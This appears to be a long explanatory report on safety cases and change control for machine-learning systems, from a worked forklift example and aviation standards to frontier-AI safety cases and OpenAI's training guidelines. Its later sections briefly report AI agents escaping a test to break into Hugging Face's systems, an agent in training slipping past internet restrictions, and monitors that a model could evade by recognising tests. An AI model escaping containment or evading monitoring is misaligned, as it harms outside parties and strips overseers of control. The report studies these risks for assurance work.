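The top claim for the forklift with both a detector and a laser scanner is that, in the mapped aisles of one warehouse, it will have a serious collision with a person no more than 5 times per 10 million hours. Five smaller claims support this one. All the figures and evidence in this example are assumed.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Only the automatic brake prevents a serious hit at most once in 100 hours | Three months of video from the aisles, reviewed for near misses |
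| The detector misses at most 1 encounter in 100 | 300 encounters without a miss |
| The scanner misses at most 1 in 250 of the people the detector misses | 750 restaged detector misses, with the scanner stopping the forklift every time |
| The brakes, wiring and controller fail dangerously at most once in 10 million hours | Makers' failure data and a fault tree |
| Conditions stay as they were during the tests | A light meter, the forklift's map, and a site rule on new clothing and layouts |

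The argument that joins them is mostly arithmetic. The rate of hits that get past both sensors is

(1/100) × (1/100) × (1/250) = 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

and the brakes, wiring and controller add 1 × 10⁻⁷, which brings the total to the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The weakest claim is the one about the scanner, because the restaged scenes may lack the steam that drifts in from a loading bay. If steam hides the person from both devices in 1 of every 100 detector misses, it causes 10⁻⁶ hits per hour, twice the limit for the whole vehicle. Checking the claim against real misses in service would be slow. A fleet of 50 forklifts has 2,000 such encounters a year and about 20 detector misses, so it would need more than 37 years to collect 750 misses.

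Small doubts also add up. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident in each of the five claims could be as little as 75 per cent confident that all five are true.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) for the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's six stages before adapting them. Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the argument that uses it. The forklift examples are invented.

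| Stage | Evidence produced | Forklift example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Safety requirements assigned to the learned component | The detector may miss 1 encounter in 100 |
| Safety requirements | The same requirements in terms that its developers can build to | Recognise a person before the forklift is within 4 metres |
| Data management | Data requirements, a report that justifies them, and separate data for training, internal tests and verification | 500 images for each combination of posture, distance and light, with the reasons for that number |
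| Model learning | The trained model, a development log and internal test results | The frozen weights, and a note on why the threshold is 0.5 |
| Verification | Results on data kept from the developers, and a log | Miss rates in warehouses that the developers never saw |
| Deployment | Results of tests in the complete system, and a log of erroneous behaviour | Staged encounters with the scanner and brakes connected |

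The stages do not run strictly in order. If the detector misses too many kneeling people during verification, the developers may have to go back to data management and collect more images. The logs are useful to a buyer, who can find out from the development log how many versions the supplier tried before one passed.

AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves the rest of the safety case to show this. So a supplier could complete all six stages perfectly for a detector whose limit of 1 in 100 came from a bad guess about near misses. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, adds that producing the evidence takes a lot of mostly manual work and that the method doesn't fully deal with models that keep learning in use.

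Imrie and colleagues extended AMLAS in 2025 to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Such a program has no fixed set of labelled images to inspect, so the data stage produces three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan. A simulator usually supplies the experience, so the requirements on data become requirements on the simulator, which must reproduce real physics, cover the operating environment and give the program the same kind of sensor readings as the real machine would.

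Requirements also change when the learned program controls the whole vehicle, becoming almost the same as the vehicle's. An engineer can mark a detector right or wrong on a single image, but can judge a steering command only as part of a sequence. Imrie and colleagues use a simulated delivery vehicle that must have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its destination before its energy runs out, and must spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. They also set a probability of 0.1 for collisions with an obstacle, presumably as a maximum, though the wording is ambiguous. One collision in ten missions would be absurd in a warehouse, but the numbers are meant to demonstrate the method and are not a standard.

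### SMIRK, a complete case in a simulator

Borg and colleagues published a full AMLAS case in *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (2023), together with the software. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for a simulated car. Its radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and another program rejects images unlike the training data.

The network must recognise 93 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres and miss no more than 7 per cent within 50 metres. In 99 per cent of sequences of five images, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. This last requirement is stricter than the other two. A network that missed 7 per cent of images independently would miss two or more in about 4 per cent of sequences, when only 1 per cent is allowed. To meet the requirement, it would need a miss rate of about 3.3 per cent, or lower if misses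 come in clusters.

SMIRK's limits look loose beside the forklift's because emergency braking assists a driver, who remains responsible for the car. Borg and colleagues chose a minimal operational design domain and trained and tested the network on images from the simulator, so their conclusion that SMIRK is safe applies only there. Nobody has shown that the simulated pedestrians resemble real ones closely enough, and that would probably be the weakest part of a safety case for a real car. The case is still valuable because anyone can read and challenge the whole argument, which suppliers rarely allow.

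### Looking for reasons a claim could be false

UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case but does not prescribe a technology or set a maximum crash rate. Much of it consists of prompts about hazards and bad arguments that developers have overlooked before. Developers must address the mandatory prompts, and for many of the others they must either address them or explain why they do not apply. The standard also calls for developers to choose measurements that would show in service that a claim has become false. On the forklift, one could be the number of times the scanner stops the vehicle for somebody the detector missed. If the fleet of 50 recorded 60 such stops a year instead of 20, the claim about the detector would be wrong, even if nobody had been hurt.

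Prompts help with problems that other people have already had. Assurance 2.0, which the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed, makes the search for problems part of the argument. Its main tool is the defeater, a specific reason why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. As Chen and colleagues explain, the developers must answer each defeater or record it openly as a risk they accept. "Steam hides people from both sensors" is a defeater for the forklift's scanner claim. The developers could test the scanner in steam, keep the forklift away from the loading bay, or write down how much steam they expect and why they can tolerate it.

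Assurance 2.0 also limits an argument to five kinds of step. Concretion turns "the forklift is safe" into a limit on serious hits per hour. Decomposition splits that limit into the five claims in the table, and calculation multiplies the rates. Evidence incorporation attaches the 300 encounters to the claim about the detector. Substitution replaces one claim with an equivalent or more useful one. For example, it could replace a claim about encounters in the warehouse with one about encounters on a test track. Most of the forklift's serious defeaters concern substitution, because volunteers on a test track expect the forklift and seldom kneel behind a pallet.

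The aim is to reach a level of confidence that no credible new information would overturn. The scanner's stop logic may deserve such confidence, but a delivery of new jackets could overturn a claim about the detector. Chen and colleagues also list open problems with Assurance 2.0, including how to measure confidence, manage remaining doubts and handle defeaters in practice. They propose a checklist covering people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and environment at every phase of development, so that developers overlook fewer claims. The checklist can improve coverage, but nobody can show that a list of defeaters is complete.

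### The Nimrod and the main criticism

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a very hot air pipe. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, had drawn up a safety case for it. The customer was a Ministry of Defence project team, and the technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

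Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). It missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. He found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, while giving its customer the impression that the job was done. In his view, a careful safety case would have been the best chance to prevent the accident.

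Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show a system is safe look for evidence that it is and give less weight to signs that it isn't. She argued that safety engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. Her criticism applies to any supplier, since a company already wants to sell the product when it writes its safety case.

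One reply is that the Nimrod's safety case came decades too late to influence the design. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should start with development and continue until the system goes out of service, so that developers can still change the product if they find a hazard they can't answer. They call a case that merely approves decisions already made "paper safety". Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but as shorter documents called risk cases, an idea the Ministry of Defence later rejected. Supporters of Assurance 2.0 reply that requiring a search for defeaters gives Leveson much of what she asks for, although a team under pressure can write weak defeaters that are easy to answer.

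These replies have merit, but they describe good safety cases, while the criticism is about what people do when they have a deadline. The Nimrod is also only one example. It proves that a bad safety case can hide a fatal hazard, but not that aircraft with safety cases have more accidents than aircraft whose makers only follow a checklist. The most practical defence may be to have someone with no stake in the result look for faults in the safety case.

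### Who may assess, and what they must know

IEC 61508 requires a functional safety assessment, in which people who are independent of the work judge whether the system has achieved functional safety. For the design of the system and its software, Part 1 ties the minimum independence to the safety integrity level:

| Level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | A person with no direct responsibility for the work |
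| SIL 2 | An independent person or an independent department |
| SIL 3 | An independent department or an independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | An independent organisation |

Where the table leaves a choice, the assessor should be the more independent one if the technology is new, the design is complex or the manufacturer lacks experience with similar designs. For other phases, such as hazard analysis, the required independence depends on how severe the consequences could be. The forklift's brake needs SIL 2, so a colleague from the same department could assess a familiar relay circuit. A learned detector is new and complex, so the manufacturer should have at least a separate department assess it. A small manufacturer without one would have to hire an outside firm.

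Since 2010 the standard has also required companies to ensure that everyone with safety responsibilities is competent, and to document it. Competence covers training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications, and the requirements get stricter as the integrity level, the possible harm or the novelty of the design increases. They are hard to meet for the forklift, because its assessment probably needs both a brake engineer and a machine learning specialist. An engineer with 20 years of experience in brakes may not notice that images of the same person appear in both the training and test data, and a machine learning specialist who may notice this may never have calculated a stopping distance.

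Independent, competent assessors still have to check the work thoroughly. QinetiQ was a separate organisation with plenty of competent engineers, so it would have met the table's requirements at any level, but Haddon-Cave found that it had approved BAE Systems' work without checking it properly.

### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Researchers began to propose safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models in about 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that developers use them to explain why a model is safe enough to deploy in a given way. That year Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sketched parts of such cases for a hypothetical model. In its scenario, tests could not rule out that the model was able to cause a catastrophe or undermine the tests and monitors themselves.

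Lee and colleagues explain why the engineering format is a poor fit for large models. Engineers of an aircraft control system specify what it should do and then show that it does it, whereas developers of a large model train it to predict text and find out afterwards what it can do. Many tasks have no agreed right answer to test against, so a safety case may have to argue that the model is no worse than the people or software it replaces. When a company builds a product on another firm's model, that firm may also change the model without notice, and the company's safety case can then fail to describe the system in use.

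Feakins and colleagues accept that the technology is new but think that AI developers use the term "safety case" while leaving out most of what a safety case contains. To justify a finished model, the published proposals mainly rely on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the test aircraft didn't crash. AI developers also make such decisions, for example whether to remove dangerous material from the training data, or whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. A safety case could record these decisions and the reasons for them. The criticism is fair, but the record would support a weaker conclusion for a model than for an aircraft, because nobody can calculate what a trained model will do from a list of removed documents.

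Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. His objection is close to Leveson's. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks during development, but they concede that current AI safety cases could turn into paper safety.

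Anthropic has since written a safety case for a real model. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman describes how his team listed nine pathways by which a model with bad aims could do harm. For each one, they wrote a couple of pages on why the evidence, including the company's monitoring, showed that the risk was low. The team had worked on such cases for more than two years and had practised on hypothetical models, but the real deployment revealed constraints that the exercises had not. A safety engineer would recognise the structure. Its top claim depends on the nine pathways covering everything important, just as a HAZOP depends on the deviations that the team thinks of. The team also judged the risk to be "low" without a numerical rate to support the rating.

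### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how an internal model built for long tasks had failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. In Assurance 2.0 terms, the failures were a defeater for any claim that rests only on the earlier tests.

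On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The guidelines cover only training, as The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, so a model that passes would need a separate argument before anyone uses it.

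The document has to cover how the company avoids rewarding bad behaviour in training, and how it contains and monitors the model. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure in more detail. A second staff member looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a newly discovered security hole, could invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

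The dissent report directly answers the Nimrod criticism by assigning one person to argue the other side. But that person is a colleague, the least independent kind of assessor that IEC 61508 recognises, which is enough only for SIL 1 or for a familiar design at SIL 2. The leaders who hold the vetoes also work for the company. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this lack of independence by opening the cases to an internal oversight body and giving auditors enough access to verify them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI developments, judged in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that fully implementing the guidelines might not be enough but would be far better than current practice.

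OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and begun to require a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. Outsiders cannot yet judge the quality of the safety cases from a description of the process.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside assessors the same kind of access that employees have. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four are separate organisations, so they meet the formal condition for the highest integrity level. Whether they are independent in practice depends on what they can see, whom they can question and what they can publish.

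Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, on terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. These are better terms than many auditors get. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, though the restrictions the article lists come largely from the announcements themselves.

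METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the survey it had proposed. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an assessor's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the arrangement much more restrictive than Altman had promised. As Mowshowitz noted, none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, though an assessor under IEC 61508 would begin with that question.

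Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. This is common in computer security and reasonable for a hole that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that a safety case is wrong if people are already relying on the model.

Even experts who are willing to assess a system may lack the competence to do it well. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt, who took part, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and that good ways to oversee many AI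 agents working together were lacking. IEC 61508 assumes that a company can find people who know how to assess its system, but such people may not exist yet for groups of AI agents.

### Which claims have engineering evidence

Claims about containment come closest to an engineering case. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. An assessor can inspect the network, and teams can attack it to test the isolation. The guidelines also require a training run to pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. A tester can check this by ignoring an alert and timing how long the run takes to pause, much as someone would test the forklift by pulling out its camera cable.

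A safety claim can be false even when evidence of this kind is good. In September, an agent in training got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Engineers could at least find that gap, close it and test the repair. OpenAI also uses teams of its strongest models to attack the containment. These attacks show how well the containment holds against those models, but not against a more capable successor. The company therefore needs new evidence for each generation of models, and that evidence doesn't give a failure rate.

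Assessors can partly measure how well monitoring works by planting examples of known bad behaviour among a model's records and counting how many the monitor finds. If it finds 297 of 300, it misses about 1 per cent of bad behaviour of the kinds the assessors thought to plant. The result doesn't cover other kinds, or a model that behaves differently because it recognises the test.

The evidence is weakest for claims about a model's aims. Apollo will assess four: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The third claim depends on the fourth, because if a model could subvert its developers' work without leaving readable reasoning, a year of clean records would look the same whether or not it had tried. Both claims could therefore fail for the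 same reason. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research.

No published safety case for a general-purpose model has a counterpart to the forklift's 5 serious hits per 10 million hours. Around the beginning of December 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They want to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains models make by reasoning in steps. Outsiders also can't verify the company's figures, because they come from its internal code. Even a perfect measure of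 capability would only determine when a developer must produce a safety case. An assessor couldn't judge whether the case succeeds until someone decided how much harm is tolerable.

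## Controlling changes and learning from failures in use

A safety case covers one version of a system in one set of conditions, but both can change, as when a supplier corrects a fault or a warehouse operator moves the racks. Changes after commissioning caused 7 of the 34 incidents in HSE's study. IEC 61508 therefore treats each change as a small development project with its own analysis, tests and records.

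### Changing conventional software

The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, publishes a template that assessors use to check safety software against the standard, including any changes to it. Suppose a poor connector on the forklift's camera cable briefly interrupts the images, and the vehicle keeps stopping for no reason. The controller brakes if no image arrives for 0.2 seconds, and the supplier wants to change this to 0.3. The procedure would run as follows:

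1. Request the change. An engineer files a dated and numbered request that gives the reason, the scope and the hazards it may affect. At 2 metres per second, the forklift would travel another 20 centimetres without a camera before it braked.
2. Analyse the impact. The engineer works out which software modules the change affects and which earlier work the company has to repeat.
3. Authorise it. Someone with the authority to do so approves the change before anyone makes it.
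4. Return to the affected phase. The 0.2 seconds came from a safety requirement, so the work restarts at the requirements and the stopping distance, not at the code.
5. Plan and make the change. The plan names competent staff, specifies the change and sets out the tests.
6. Verify again. The engineers retest the changed module and the modules it affects, then validate the whole system. They also repeat old tests to check that everything else still works.
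7. Record it. The record links the request to the analysis, the new version and the test results.

The company must also keep master copies and be able to rebuild earlier versions, so it can return to the old software if the new version causes trouble. *So What's an Impact Analysis*, a blog post from the functional safety company exida, advises engineers to keep asking why a problem occurred until they reach its root cause. Here that would be the connector, and replacing it might make the software change unnecessary.

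The procedure depends on modular software. The template specifies modules that each do one job and have few connections to the others. If the timer sends a single signal that only two other modules read, the engineer can trace the effects of the change to those three modules and concentrate on them. Modules can still affect each other in ways the design doesn't show, for example by competing for processor time, which is one reason to retest the whole system.

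### Why retraining defeats impact analysis

Retraining can change nearly all of the detector's 20 million weights, so an impact analysis would have to list its entire behaviour as affected. An invented detector with only two weights shows how fixing one mistake can cause another. It measures how upright a shape is, *u*, and how strongly it stands out from the background, *c*, and recognises a person when

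*s* = 1.0*u* + 0.3*c*

is above zero. A standing woman in a dark coat has *u* = 0.4 and *c* = −0.8, so she scores 0.16 and the detector recognises her. A man kneeling in a bright jacket has *u* = −0.5 and *c* = 1.0, so he scores −0.2 and the detector misses him. The developers train it on his image, which moves the weights to 0.9 and 0.5. He now scores 0.05, but she scores −0.04, and the detector misses her instead.

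Developers usually keep the old images in the training set, which limits this effect. But training favours common cases, so the model can still get worse on the woman's image if few others resemble it.

Engineers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work. Suppose the old detector misses 100 of 10,000 test encounters and the new one misses 80. The new detector may have fixed 20 misses and introduced none, or fixed all 100 and introduced 80 new ones. Developers have to compare the two detectors' results on each encounter to find out which happened.

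An updated model can make errors on cases that the old model got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan and colleagues, 2021) calls these errors negative flips. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie and colleagues, 2021) found them in updated language models across the tasks in GLUE, a standard set of language tests. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff and colleagues, 2024) found that they occur even when the new model does better on average. Its training method removed up to 40 per cent of the negative flips between two generations of Meta's Llama models.

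An update can also lower a model's average accuracy on a particular task. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could tell prime numbers from composite ones. The March 2023 version was right 84 per cent of the time and the June version 51 per cent, about as good as guessing. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over the same period. A product built on GPT-4 could have lost this ability without its developer changing anything.

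None of these studies measured a safety function, so they don't show how often a retrained person detector would regress. But even a very low rate would matter for the forklift. If an update made the brake miss 1 in 10,000 encounters that it used to handle, those new misses alone would be twice the allowed rate of 1 in 20,000.

### The forklift retrained every quarter

Suppose the supplier has 500 forklifts in service with the same detector and no scanner. Each runs for 1,000 hours a quarter, so together they run for 500,000. By the rule for failure-free testing, a quarter without a serious hit rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above

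3 ÷ 500,000 = 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

which is 12 times the target of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Showing that one version meets the target would take 6 million hours, or three years. If the supplier retrains the detector every quarter, the count starts again each time.

Adding the quarters together doesn't solve this. If eleven versions never hit anyone and the twelfth has a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶, the average over three years is exactly on target, but the version now in use has 12 times the target rate.

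The supplier can get more evidence by replaying all the recorded encounters through each new detector before release. The fleet would record about 5,000 encounters a quarter, or 60,000 in three years. Replay is a much better test than waiting for a collision, but only if the developers haven't trained the detector on the same recordings. They will be tempted to, especially on the encounters that the old detector missed. The older recordings also show outdated lamps and clothing, and replay doesn't test the brakes.

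This conflicts with another piece of safety advice. The National Academies say that a system in an open world, where new kinds of objects keep appearing, needs a continuous loop in which its developers detect novelties, collect data on them and retrain. Each round may make the forklift safer, but it also leaves the supplier with less evidence about the version in use. The supplier has several ways to handle this:

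| Choice | Lowest rate that a clean service record can support | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the detector | 3 times the target after one year, the target after three | Known faults remain and the warehouse changes |
| Retrain once a year | 3 times the target, just before the next update | A fault may wait a year for correction |
| Retrain each quarter within agreed limits | 12 times the target | Most of the evidence has to come from tests before release |
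| Retrain freely behind a scanner that doesn't change | The scanner's record continues through every update | The forklift also stops for pallets |

Freezing the detector keeps the evidence valid only while conditions stay the same. In *ARC-2*, a draft proposal from the company Wybe Labs, Eide and Holt (2026) point out that an unchanged model can fall outside the conditions of its certification when its surroundings change. They would then recertify it for the new conditions or revise its operational design domain. If the model's own behaviour had changed, they would restrict what it may do.

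The scanner is the best choice for the forklift, but only if it meets the limit of 1 miss in 20,000 by itself. In the cheaper design, which relies on both devices, a retrained detector could miss as many people as before, but more of them in steam, where the scanner misses them too. Serious hits would then rise even though nobody had changed the scanner.

### Changes approved in advance

Much medical software has no equivalent of the scanner to fall back on. A change to such software may also require a new application to the FDA. The manufacturer can describe future changes in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

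The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The guidance, which National Law Review dates to 18 August 2025, applies to all three main routes to the US market, including the one for the highest-risk devices. The version it replaced, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divided the method for making changes into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. It also recommended linking each planned change to the part of the method that covers it. Both versions are recommendations, so a manufacturer can use another approach that meets the law.

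Under IEC 61508, an engineer analyses a specific change. A change control plan for a machine learning model has to assess a type of change before the new data exist, so it relies heavily on the tests that each retrained model must pass.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software for diagnosing a disease that scars the lungs. The retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease that it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The manufacturer also had to check that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for any patient subgroup it compared.

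The original targets limit how far performance can slip over a series of updates, which comparing each version only with the one before would not do. However, a new version could still meet these conditions while misdiagnosing patients whom the old one diagnosed correctly, provided it correctly diagnosed as many others in the same subgroup whom the old one had misdiagnosed.

Manufacturers haven't used these plans much so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 per cent) had one, more than half of them in radiology. The count doesn't show how many manufacturers then updated their devices, or whether patients benefited. *AEGIS* notes that devices on the market generally stay locked after authorisation, and any change still requires controlled validation.

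A proposed reform would bring such plans into European medical device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* warns that the plans cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it submits its application, and that manufacturers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee them. A plan also doesn't reduce the evidence a new version needs. If a regulator approved quarterly retraining for the forklift in advance, each version would still have only 500,000 hours of service.

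### Monitoring in use

Companies that maintain safety equipment use proof tests to find hardware failures that would otherwise stay hidden until someone needed the part. If a relay fails at a rate of *λ* per hour and the company tests it every *T* hours, a failure goes unnoticed for half that interval on average. The chance that the relay is out of order when needed is therefore about

*λT*/2.

With an assumed *λ* of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a test every 4,000 hours gives an average probability of failure on demand of 1 in 500, and a test every 1,000 hours gives 1 in 2,000. A proof test can reveal only faults in the functions it exercises. A technician who holds a white board in front of the scanner each morning can confirm that it still works, but not that it detects black trousers.

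For the learned detector, an equivalent test would be to run a fixed set of images through it every week. This would reveal a corrupted file, but otherwise the scores would never change, because weights don't wear out. Placing a printed figure in front of the camera would reveal a dirty lens. Neither test would detect a change in how people look, such as staff wearing new jackets.

Drift detection compares recent inputs or outputs with those from the original tests to find such changes. The forklift could track average brightness, for example, or the share of scores between 0.1 and 0.5. Eide and Holt suggest measuring the distance between the two sets of data statistically, but concede that nobody can observe a system's total distance from its certified state, so companies have to rely on partial indicators. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices also discusses monitoring plans to detect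 data drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*.

Drift detection works best for changes that affect many images, such as new lamps. If reflective jackets appear in 1 encounter in 2,000, the 500 forklifts will have only two or three such encounters in a quarter, too few to change an average noticeably. The alarm may also go off for harmless changes, such as darker winter afternoons.

Accident reports can also miss a gradual decline in performance. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture such a decline, because it isn't a reportable event. Each wrong diagnosis may look like an ordinary error, and the rise in errors shows only if someone counts them all.

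Near misses give earlier warning than injuries. If the forklifts had both sensors, the supplier could count how often the scanner stops a vehicle for someone the detector missed, as in the forklift's safety case. The 500 forklifts would record about 50 such stops a quarter, whereas at the target rate they would have a serious hit only about once a year. But the count would leave out the most dangerous cases, in which both sensors miss someone.

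As in testing, a near miss can go unnoticed because the person moved in time. In an example from Dietterich, a pedestrian jumps clear of a self-driving car, and the car registers that it kept the required 2 metres away. He thinks that the theory for recognising such cases exists but that AI still needs practical methods. Until those exist, the warehouse needs reports from staff, who may not bother to report or may fear blame.

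The National Academies recommend that operators of safety-critical learned systems report crashes and near misses to an independent body, as in civil aviation. That body would analyse the causes, and operators would have to upgrade systems already in use to remove those causes. Independence matters because a company that investigates its own accident can control what outsiders learn about it. AI laboratories also investigate their own accidents.

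### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after some collisions so that they would not block traffic. According to Exponent, an engineering consultancy that examined the crash for Cruise, the software wrongly concluded that something had hit the side of the car. A side camera captured the lower legs of the woman under the car, but the software did not keep track of them. Cruise had not foreseen that this fallback, pulling over, could kill someone under the car.

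Testing was unlikely to reveal this hazard. Cruise later estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, and ruling out even a rate of one per 10 million miles would have taken 30 million miles without such a crash. Hazard analysis was more likely to reveal it, because an STPA team would have asked when the command to pull over could itself do harm, and could plausibly have identified the case of a person under the car.

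The car's records showed what had happened, but regulators did not get a full account. Cruise staff met officials the next day and played them a video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff had meant to rely on the video and did not mention the dragging aloud. It also found that connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency, while Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the full video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

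Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, also left out the dragging. In 2024, the company agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty. Later that year, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to update the software that controls their response to a crash, so that they would stay where they were in similar cases. Developers can write much of this kind of change as an explicit rule, trace the modules it affects and retest them. The software's failure to keep track of the woman's legs is harder to correct, because a learned perception system has to be retrained to recognise people under a car, and retraining could make it perform worse elsewhere.

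## Whether AI developers adopted these practices

Cruise had to report its crash to a federal regulator, and paid penalties for leaving out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Makers of vehicles, aircraft, medical devices and machinery all work under similar rules, so the question for them is mostly how well they follow practices already set out in a law or standard. Developers of general-purpose models have adopted the same practices mainly by choice, and tightened several of them only after accidents in 2026.

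### Makers of regulated products

Each American safety regulator covers its own sector. The National Academies list the Occupational Safety and Health Administration for workplace robots, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for cars and the FDA for medical devices. Each sector has risk management standards, most of which require manufacturers to control versions and to retest and recertify a safety system after a change.

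The Federal Aviation Administration usually joins the development of an aircraft's safety system early enough for its staff to object to a hazard analysis before the design depends on it. NHTSA usually gets involved near the end of a car's development, and in Cruise's case the correction was a recall.

Medical software often relies on a person instead. Hospitals commonly use machine learning to interpret scans because a doctor remains responsible for the patient. The National Academies' committee considers this inconsistent with most safety-critical practice, where manufacturers show before deployment that the system is safe without human intervention. Uber similarly relied on its operator in Tempe.

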